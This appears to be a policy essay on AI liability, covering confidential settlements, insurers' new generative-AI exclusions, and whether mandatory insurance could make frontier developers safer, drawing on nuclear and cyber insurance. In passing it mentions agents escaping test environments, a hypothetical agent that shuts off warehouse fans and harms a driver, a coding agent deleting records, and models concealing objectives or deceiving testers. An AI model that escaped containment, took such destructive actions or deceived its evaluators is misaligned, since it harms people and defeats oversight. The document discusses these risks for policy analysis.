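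Other industries provide clearer evidence of the harm secrecy can do. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed. It had been settling suits over such crashes for years, often confidentially. The New York Times reported in 2001 that by 1996 a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had recognised the pattern but not told the federal regulator. They feared that an investigation that found nothing would damage their cases. Of the 203 deaths reported by then, 190 had happened after 1996. An earlier warning would not have prevented all of them, because the regulator would have needed time to act. The silence was also partly the choice of the victims' own lawyers, and a ban on court seals would not have changed that.

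General Motors fitted some of its cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Brooke Melton died in one of these cars in Georgia in 2010. By April 2013, an engineer working for her family had found that GM had changed the switch in later cars without changing the part number. GM settled with the family confidentially that September and didn't begin its recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The lawsuit uncovered the fault that GM's own investigations had missed for years, but the public didn't learn of it for about ten months. GM's slow internal process may explain that delay better than the settlement does.

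Court seals can hide evidence for years. In 1984 a San Francisco jury found against Dow Corning in a suit over a silicone breast implant, after the plaintiff's lawyers uncovered internal memos about leaks and missing safety research. The company settled during the appeal, and the memos stayed secret until the early 1990s, when American regulators restricted the implants. But in 1999 the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases that most later plaintiffs blamed on them. Internal documents can show that a company was careless without showing that its product was as dangerous as the public assumes.

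These cases are famous because the secrets were bad ones, so they may not be typical. The best broader evidence is a 2019 Reuters investigation, *How Judges Added to the Grim Toll of Opioids*, which examined 115 of the largest federal product liability litigations of the previous 20 years. It found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of them, and gave no explanation in 85% of those.

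In 2004 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, published *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*. The study found such agreements in only one in 227 civil cases, and the complaint was public in 97% of those cases. But it counted only settlements filed with a court, and most settlements are private contracts that no court sees. A public complaint is useful, but it contains only what the plaintiff knew before discovery.

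### Why keep anything confidential?

Secrecy has benefits, and the strongest one for chatbots is probably privacy. In the copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, almost all from users who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order limited who could read the conversations. Without protective orders, judges would have to either expose users like these or refuse plaintiffs the evidence.

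Some of a developer's documents would also be dangerous to publish. A report on how an agent escaped from its test environment could help other developers contain theirs, but it might also show an attacker which defences fail. The same is true of tests that measure how much a model helps with biological weapons. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to keep a document about a hazard secret, although a rival could learn a lot from a developer's training methods.

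Confidentiality can also get victims paid sooner. A company will often pay extra for silence, and a family that needs money for medical care may reasonably take it. The law professor Arthur Miller argued in 1991 that protective orders also make discovery faster, because companies would otherwise fight over every request. But the next victim has no say in the bargain. In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled confidential settlements and found that allowing them lowers the average safety of companies' products.

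Many of these interests don't conflict. Garcia could keep the amount she received private without hiding the results of Character.AI's tests. A judge can let plaintiffs share documents with regulators and with lawyers in similar cases without making the documents public. In a 1987 case over GM fuel tanks, the Texas Supreme Court approved such sharing between litigants. A security-sensitive report could likewise go to a government body with the expertise to use it.

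### Laws against secrecy

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard or information that would help people protect themselves from one. It also makes private agreements to conceal a hazard unenforceable, and lets news organisations challenge them. Trade secrets keep their protection only if they aren't relevant to the hazard. In the same year, Texas adopted a court rule that presumes that documents about public health and safety are open to the public, including some that the parties never filed, but it lets the parties keep the settlement amount private.

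There is little evidence on how much these laws achieve. Both were in force throughout the 1990s, and many of the Firestone crashes happened in hot states such as Florida and Texas, yet the pattern stayed hidden until 2000. Most of the injury suits against OpenAI are in California, where a similar bill on defective products failed in 2022. Garcia sued in federal court in Florida. Federal judges apply their own rules on sealing, but Florida's law might still prevent Character.AI from enforcing a promise to conceal a hazard.

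The Act applies most directly to Florida's own suit against OpenAI, which is back in a state court. If discovery in that case turns up evidence that ChatGPT endangers its users, OpenAI will find it hard to keep it sealed. But the Act defines a public hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", so a record of an agent that nearly did serious damage in a test but hurt nobody probably wouldn't be covered.

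## What AI risks do insurers cover and exclude?

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but they have few for AI. Confidential settlements hide some claims, though there may be few overall. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

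Insurers have nevertheless started to specify which AI losses they will cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that insurers expressly cover some of the resulting losses and exclude others, while older policies don't mention the rest.

### Silent AI cover

A policy provides silent AI cover if its general terms include an AI loss and nothing in it excludes one. For example, a general liability policy covers the policyholder's liability for an accidental injury, whether a person or an AI model caused it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered silently, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

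Two law firms' guides for policyholders, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, explain which ordinary policies might cover an AI loss. The main ones are:

| Policy | What it usually covers | An AI loss it might cover | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some defamation and privacy claims | An agent switches off a warehouse's fans and poisons a driver | Purely financial losses |
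| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from a faulty technology product or service | A coding agent deletes a customer's records | Injury |
| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and some fraud | A criminal uses a cloned voice to obtain a payment | Injury and physical damage |
| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders say executives misled them about a model's safety | Injury |

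An AI company could have both technology errors and omissions insurance and general liability insurance, and still not be covered for a death linked to its chatbot. Technology errors and omissions policies often exclude injuries, which insurers expect general liability policies to cover. But general liability policies for technology companies often exclude professional services, and an insurer could argue that a chatbot's advice is one. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is a service might therefore protect the company from strict liability but reduce its insurance coverage.

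Older exclusions written without AI in mind can also exclude AI losses. For instance, the warehouse owner's insurer might cite the standard pollution exclusion, and American courts disagree about whether it applies to indoor carbon monoxide. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that policyholders should currently worry more about exclusions like these than about the new AI exclusions.

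Because lawsuits are slow, it matters which year's policy applies. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. Directors and officers policies and errors and omissions policies usually cover claims that arrive during the policy year, as the lawyer David Halbreich explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). An insurer that adds an AI exclusion to a general liability policy in 2027 would still owe cover for a death in 2025. If it adds one to a directors and officers policy, it could avoid paying new claims over decisions executives made years earlier.

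A developer has to pay some losses itself, whatever its insurance policy says. For example, California generally doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so OpenAI itself would probably have to pay any that the Raines won.

### The new exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that insurers across the United States use. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional endorsements (additions that change a policy's terms) for generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, describes the coverage each one removes.

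| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Still covered | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Removed | Never part of this policy |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, some invasions of privacy and some copyright infringement in advertisements. A products and completed operations policy covers harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished. CG 40 48 excludes the most obvious risk for a business that lets a chatbot write its marketing, but CG 40 47 matters far more for a company facing wrongful death suits over its chatbot.

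All three endorsements define generative AI as a machine-learning model that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The warehouse agent's harmful output was a command to a fan, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as content or a response. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents, according to Hindustan Times, so it may think the present wording is not enough.

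CG 40 47 excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI, so it may apply even when AI played only a small part in a loss. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse to pay. The insurer might lose in court, since judges generally read exclusions narrowly, but no leading case has yet tested the wording.

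The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute". Insurance Journal reports that Berkley designed it for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefits). It excludes claims over the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so it might apply even if only a supplier used AI. It also excludes claims that the policyholder failed to detect someone else's AI-generated content or had inadequate internal policies on AI.

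Berkley's exclusion defines AI to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it applies to a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot. A policy with this exclusion would be nearly worthless to OpenAI, because most of its business is developing AI.

### Filed exclusions and actual policies

American insurers generally have to file a new policy form with each state's regulator, and they often file forms that they may never use. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, which means that the insurer could use the form, but not necessarily that any customer's policy contained it.

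These numbers also overstate how many insurers are adding exclusions, because an insurer that files in every state probably adds dozens of records. Insuraviews, a company that tracks these filings, analyzed those from early 2026 and found that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions.

Regulators have rarely objected. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. Insuraviews put approvals at just over 41% and rejections at less than 1%. Its approval rate may be lower because it includes requests that regulators hadn't yet decided. When regulators rejected a form, it was often because the wording was too broad or didn't define generative AI properly.

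There is much less evidence about actual policies. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that, according to the broker Gallagher, exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies. But in November 2026 Bloomberg Law still described a "limited rollout".

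Erin Kenneally is more pessimistic, and thinks most companies that have lost AI cover don't know it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company wants to supply insurers with data on AI risk. But companies could easily miss an exclusion, because a renewal can change several parts of a long policy at once. Nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that carry an exclusion, so it's hard to say who is right.

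Companies may lose cover for their largest losses first. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of the underlying policy. A company could therefore still be covered for a $1 million claim but lose cover for most of a $50 million one.

Insurers that exclude AI also risk losing customers. In October 2026 Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to avoid any insurer that did so. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's broking business, argued that AI is often only one of several causes of a familiar kind of accident, so insurers can't separate it out. He has a point, although brokers also have a financial interest in opposing exclusions because they are paid to find cover for clients.

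### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures. TechInformed names Munich Re, AXA XL, Armilla and Vouch among the sellers. Others include Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works.

Most of these products are for businesses that use AI. Testudo's policy covers claims over errors, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and leaked data caused by a model's output. Big “I” told agents before the policy's launch that Testudo wouldn't require invasive audits. It also said Testudo wouldn't yet insure developers, or companies that customise a general-purpose model for a particular use.

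Other insurers examine AI systems more closely, often running simulations to estimate how frequently a system makes mistakes. Hindustan Times describes this as a de facto audit. Underwriters also ask AI companies for evaluation results, bias tests and model cards, which summarize what a model can do and how its developer tested it. An insurer may later deny a claim because the company gave a wrong answer, so the company has a reason to be accurate and perhaps to promise less.

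Some policies would fit frontier models badly. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, so a business that moved to a newer model mid-year would have to declare the new model too. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model produces its output, so on a strict reading this exclusion would apply to all frontier models.

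Frontier developers can buy specialist AI cover, but only in small amounts. Insurers sell it partly because an outsider's willingness to take some of the risk reassures regulators and investors. Munich Re covers model errors only up to $50 million, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

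*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, is more optimistic. It argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the whole industry coordinated.

Demand from other businesses is harder to judge. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Yet Kenneally says most companies haven't bought an AI policy. Companies that had already suffered a serious AI incident tended to be keener on insurance, which worries insurers because the riskiest customers may be the first to buy.

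### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

The best public figure for a frontier developer's cover comes from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that another person familiar with the policy put the amount significantly lower, and that everyone agreed it fell far short of the possible losses. The full $300 million would pay a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors.

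OpenAI had also considered insuring itself with investors' money, perhaps through a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to PYMNTS. A captive can set money aside for claims, but OpenAI's investors, not an outside underwriter, would bear the loss. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a captive or a dedicated reserve.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic was using its own money towards the $1.5 billion settlement, though EconoFact says it is unclear how much. This doesn't show that Anthropic insures itself in any organised way, because it could pay this settlement from cash without setting money aside for future claims.

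Both companies also hold ordinary business insurance, which Asianet Newsable calls "traditional" coverage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

### The exclusions that were already there

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from many customers can then pay for the few who have accidents. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. They can't easily absorb thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model.

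Ordinary policies already exclude several kinds of disaster for much the same reason, and Trout notes that they typically leave out catastrophic risks. The exclusions most relevant to AI are:

- **War.** Some insurers now exclude war "regardless of the means used, including cyber means". Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has also required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.
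- **Nuclear accidents.** Most property and liability policies exclude them, and the United States has a separate compensation scheme for nuclear power.
- **Infrastructure failure.** Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of the electricity grid, telephone networks or internet outside the policyholder's control.
- **Disease.** Many insurers added exclusions for communicable diseases after Covid-19, and these could apply to an engineered pandemic.

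War exclusions are especially hard to apply to hacking. The drug company Merck lost heavily in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Its insurers cited a war exclusion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion required military action. Newer policy wording makes it harder for policyholders to argue that only military action is excluded. An insurer would still have to show who was responsible for an attack, which is difficult when governments act through criminal groups.

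Cyber policies also usually exclude injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian report on CNBC's coverage. If a hostile state stole a frontier model and used it to black out a region for a month, the victims' insurers could cite the war and infrastructure exclusions, and cyber insurers could refuse claims for hospital deaths. The victims would then have more reason to sue the developer, whose insurer might also cite the war exclusion.

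Terrorism is a partial exception. A 2002 American law requires insurers to offer many businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses.

### What an exclusion changes

CSIS says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" and argues that for many American businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. An exclusion is a sign that insurers find a risk hard to price, and a cautious hospital might delay buying an AI system because of it. But businesses in general haven't treated AI as prohibited. A Bain & Company report cited by Big "I" found that 95% of American companies use generative AI. Most of them may still have silent cover, so CSIS's argument would be properly tested only if insurers started refusing claims.

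An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect. In the warehouse example, the developer's insurer paid most of the settlement and then insisted on a new safeguard. With CG 40 47 on the policy, the insurer could have refused to pay, and it would have gained nothing by asking how the agent worked or insisting on a safeguard, even though the agent was just as dangerous.

But the policyholder would have more reason to be careful, because it would bear the loss itself. This helps only if the company knows about the exclusion and could afford to pay for an accident. A small warehouse business might go bankrupt, which would leave the driver uncompensated and give her more reason to sue the developer.

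Most of the policies insurers are changing belong to businesses that use AI, not to the few that develop it. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a Gallagher Re report that found that companies deploying other firms' AI tools bear most of the risk. When these companies lose cover, they can shift some of the risk back to the developer by asking it to raise its contractual liability limit, carry more insurance or promise to pay certain claims against them.

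In late 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. A large bank could ask a developer for similar protection against injuries or security failures, and could choose another developer if the first refused. But a ten-person building firm would probably have to accept the standard terms.

Even the bank would mainly negotiate over losses it could suffer, rather than attacks on strangers. None of its contracts cover an agent that escapes from the developer's own tests.

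## When does insurance make the insured safer?

A company that buys liability insurance has less to lose from an accident, so moral hazard alone would make it less careful. But the insurer has money at stake and may push the company to be more careful than it was before insurance. Whether the company ends up safer depends on which effect is larger. Lawyers and economists argued about this long before anyone suggested insurance as a way to regulate AI.

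### The dispute over "regulation by insurance"

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that insurers inspect their customers, charge more for bad risks, set safety standards and pay for research. Car insurance provides some of the best examples. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes the results, and insurers lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

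Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make the insured safer. Competition is one reason. If an insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the factory a lower premium the next year. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz don't count deductibles as a tool against moral hazard, because a deductible is just the uninsured part of the loss.

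Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. In a 2015 study of insurance against discrimination suits, the sociologist Shauhin Talesh found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did much less to improve how employers treated their workers.

The statistical evidence is mixed too. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that car insurance had increased traffic deaths in the United States, which is consistent with moral hazard. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that costly leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after a state closed its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, which the fund had not done. This is good evidence that insurance does more to prevent harm when its price depends on the risk, but it doesn't show that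 insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

### What insurance might correct

Trout tries to explain why the results differ so much. His employer sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research. He first asks what would stop an uninsured company from taking enough care. If nothing would, an insurer can't improve on the company's own decisions and can only weaken its incentives. If something would, he then asks whether the insurer would do enough to correct it and to outweigh the moral hazard.

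Trout doubts that frontier developers' main problem is a lack of assets. He thinks competition does much to distort their incentives. Developers have good commercial reasons to stop their models inventing facts, because customers want reliable answers. But research into rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and a startup that falls behind may lose its investors long before any catastrophe happens. An insurer that covers several developers has no stake in which of them wins, so it can ask them all for the same precautions.

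Competitors can copy safety research, so a developer that finds a better way to control an untrustworthy model pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covered the whole industry would benefit from fewer claims whichever developer used the discovery.

Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, led to a backlash against every American nuclear operator, including the careful ones. Trout expects an AI accident on that scale to cause a similar backlash against AI companies. Each developer therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful, but also a reason to cut corners on safety and let the others bear most of the damage.

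The last distortion is overconfidence, which van der Merwe and colleagues also worried about. Insurers tend to do the opposite and charge more when they are unsure, because an insurer that wins business by underestimating risks eventually loses money on it.

Trout's argument is mostly theoretical, and his evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is modest. He cites news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority. But he finds little reason to make insurance compulsory for small accidents involving customers, which goes against his employer's commercial interest because companies like his currently cover that kind of AI risk.

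### When insurers make the effort

Inspecting a customer costs money, so insurers do more of it where a single policy could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. For smaller policies on a new risk, an insurer can sell limited cover, wait for claims and adjust its prices. It can't learn about catastrophes this way, because the first claim might bankrupt it. Insurers usually avoid such risks, but those that take them on have to work out in advance how an accident could happen.

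The type of insurer also matters. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so they keep whatever it saves by preventing accidents. They also understand one another's business and can pressure a careless member. Trout finds that mutuals account for nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting like regulators. Even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that insurers who specialise in one industry can be good at reducing losses.

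An insurer with no competitors keeps the benefit of its own safety research, which removes one of Abraham and Schwarcz's objections. But negligence law gives such an insurer a reason not to develop better safeguards. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If the insurer develops a better safeguard, courts may start to expect it of all its customers, and the insurer will have to pay when any of them fails to use it. It would therefore rather bring the worst companies up to the existing standard than raise the standard.

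Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which removes the insurer's reason to keep the standard of care low. It also leaves less to dispute in court, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment than preparing to defend against claims.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American utilities wouldn't build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell them enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the most coverage that private insurers would offer, then $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. Insurers pooled their money to provide the private coverage through what is now American Nuclear Insurers. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with a scheme in which operators pay for one another's accidents.

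The scheme now has two layers. The operator of each site buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. This second layer adds around $15 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

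Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including cleanup of the plant itself, is roughly ten times what the two American layers could pay.

The private layer provides most of the inspection. Nuclear engineers at American Nuclear Insurers visit plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor that can raise its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This suggests that the insurers are measuring something real, but also raises the question of how much they add to what the regulator already knows.

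Contributions to the shared layer don't depend on safety, so a careful operator would pay as much per reactor as a careless one. That should have given operators a reason to watch each other, but they set up no effective body to do so between 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The plant already had both layers of cover when the accident happened. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, so the other operators never had to contribute.

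They did respond to the damage to their reputation. Later in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer formed after INPO, requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

INPO is influential, but it has sometimes needed the government's help. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that its operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO blamed the company's senior managers, and its criticism helped force out the chief executive. According to Trout, INPO has arranged such dismissals by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

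Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example of insurers making a serious effort to improve safety, but it only partly supports a similar scheme for AI. NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, which they have plenty of other reasons to protect, and the cost of replacing their lost electricity. American Nuclear Insurers, which isn't a mutual, covers harm to neighbours. It's also hard to say how much insurance contributed to the industry's improvement after 1979, because the federal regulator tightened its rules at the same time.

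There is some evidence that nuclear insurers estimated a rare risk well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied about one serious accident for every 400 years of running a reactor. A 1975 study for the government had estimated one for every 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

But a premium also includes a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than their prices implied. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core meltdown. Either the plants have become much safer or one in 400 was too high.

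### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have mostly failed to make their customers more secure, and that AI insurers would face similar difficulties.

One difficulty is that insurers have poor data. Companies that have been hacked prefer to keep it quiet, insurers have only recently begun to pool their claims records, and old claims are an unreliable guide to new ones because attackers change their methods. Insurers therefore base their prices largely on things they can easily check, such as a company's size and industry. These help predict the cost of a breach, but pricing based on them gives the company no reason to improve its security.

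Insurers ask about security, usually in a questionnaire. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, but Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Travelers had evidently relied on the company's answer until there was a claim to investigate.

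Price competition makes it harder for insurers to check customers thoroughly, because an insurer that asks difficult questions can lose customers to one with a shorter form and a lower premium. But after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, cyber insurance premiums rose and many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication. So cyber insurers can enforce a useful standard when their customers have few alternatives.

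The most worrying practice Schwarcz and Wolff describe begins after a breach, when the insurer often refers the customer to a law firm. The firm then hires the technical investigators, in the hope that their findings will count as confidential legal advice. This doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its breach.

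Schwarcz and Wolff found in earlier research with Daniel Woods that lawyers often tell investigators to limit what they write down, or to write no report at all. The company then has a poorer record of what went wrong, and the insurer loses information that could have helped it protect other customers.

Trout defends cyber insurers on the grounds that they have priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, well below the 40% to 60% that insurers typically aim for. He attributes the worse results of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. The pandemic probably explains part of the change, but ransomware gangs had started to target large organisations before it began.

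These figures measure insurers' profits, not their customers' security. An insurer can stay profitable by raising premiums and excluding the worst attacks while its customers are hacked as often as before. Trout acknowledges that good overall pricing is weak evidence that insurers can tell a careful company from a careless one, and that exclusions account for some of the profit.

### Which does frontier AI resemble?

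Frontier AI has some of the features that helped nuclear insurers and several that hindered cyber insurers.

| | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policyholders | Dozens of operators | A very large number of businesses | A handful of developers |
| Can one cause produce many claims at once? | Possibly, if several plants share a design fault | Yes, through widely used software | Yes, through a widely used model |
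| How quickly does the risk change? | Over years | Over months | Over weeks or months |
| Loss history | Few accidents, but detailed records of smaller faults | Many claims, poorly shared | Few claims |
| What the insurer can inspect | The plant | Mostly the customer's answers and its public-facing systems | Whatever the developer agrees to show |

With only a handful of developers to cover, an insurer could afford to assign a team of engineers to each one. But it couldn't spread a large loss very widely. Suppose five developers form a mutual insurer, and each has a 1% chance every year of causing a $20 billion loss. The mutual would need to collect $1 billion a year to cover the expected losses. But there is about a 40% chance that at least one developer would cause such a loss in the first ten years, when the mutual would have collected no more than $10 billion.

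So the mutual would need outside capital, or the right to demand more money from its members after an accident, as the nuclear scheme can. The calculation also assumes that accidents at different developers are independent. If their models shared a weakness, two claims could come at the same time.

The speed of development is a bigger problem. Epoch AI found that the most capable model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about seven times during a one-year policy, and an inspection at renewal would soon be out of date. An insurer could instead examine the developer's procedures for testing and releasing models, which change more slowly, and require notice before every major release.

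To judge a release, the insurer would need the developer's evaluations, its records of near misses and probably access to the model itself. The developer's lawyers might object, because sharing a document with an insurer can weaken the claim that it is confidential, and a plaintiff might then obtain it in discovery. The developer could respond by writing less down, as hacked companies do. Even full access might not be enough, since Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

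### A narrow scheme and a broad one

Trout doesn't expect useful insurance against AI catastrophes to appear without government action, because the developers he considers most overconfident are the least likely to buy it and insurers don't want to sell it. He therefore favours a law requiring frontier developers to carry it, though he thinks a different version of such a law would achieve little.

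| | The broad scheme he rejects | The narrow scheme he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover? | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| For what? | A wide range of harms, including small ones | Specified catastrophic risks |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Can insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Who can provide the cover? | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only a financially strong insurer that isn't a pure captive |

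Trout predicts that if the law allowed pure captives, which insure only their owners, the largest developers would insure themselves, and no outsider would check their judgement. Smaller companies would buy from insurers competing on price, most of which would exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. This would look much like today's cyber insurance market.

Under the narrow scheme, insurers would probably refuse to sell anyone $2 billion of cover on their own. Trout thinks cover would become hard to find above about $500 million. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes insurers pool their money to provide the cover. Either way, a single specialist insurer would probably cover all frontier developers.

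The premium wouldn't influence developers much. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic takes in about that much in a day. On the assumptions used earlier, delaying a release by four weeks would cost it about $260 million, so it would lose money on the delay even if the insurer waived the entire premium in return.

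The insurer's power would come mainly from the conditions it sets. If a developer can't legally operate without cover, an insurer can block a model's release by refusing to cover it until the developer has done more tests. The $2 billion matters less, since Anthropic could pay that much from its own cash. The scheme's main benefit would be to give someone outside the company the authority to inspect it and a financial reason to do so.

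A mutual would not be a fully outside party, however, because the developers would own it. Peer pressure probably worked better among nuclear operators than it would among AI developers. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies whose regulators let them charge customers for safety improvements, so an operator could help another plant without losing business to it. AI developers compete for the same customers. A mutual's members might agree to be lenient with each other, or a majority might use safety conditions to hold back whichever developer was ahead. Trout's requirement that the insurer have a high financial rating would make it harder for the mutual to underprice the risk, but wouldn't prevent disputes over whose model was too dangerous to release.

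### Objections to the narrow scheme

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are riskier. Trout largely accepts this but points out that a government agency would have the same difficulty. Insurers could still require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. They could also charge according to how widely a developer's models are used. This wouldn't reward a developer for making its models safer, but it would discourage wide deployment, and Trout thinks competition leads developers to deploy too widely.

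These replies are reasonable for known dangers. Multi-factor authentication was already a well-tested safeguard when insurers demanded it. Nobody has an equally reliable safeguard against a model that deceives its testers, so an insurer would have no established standard for deciding when a developer had done enough.

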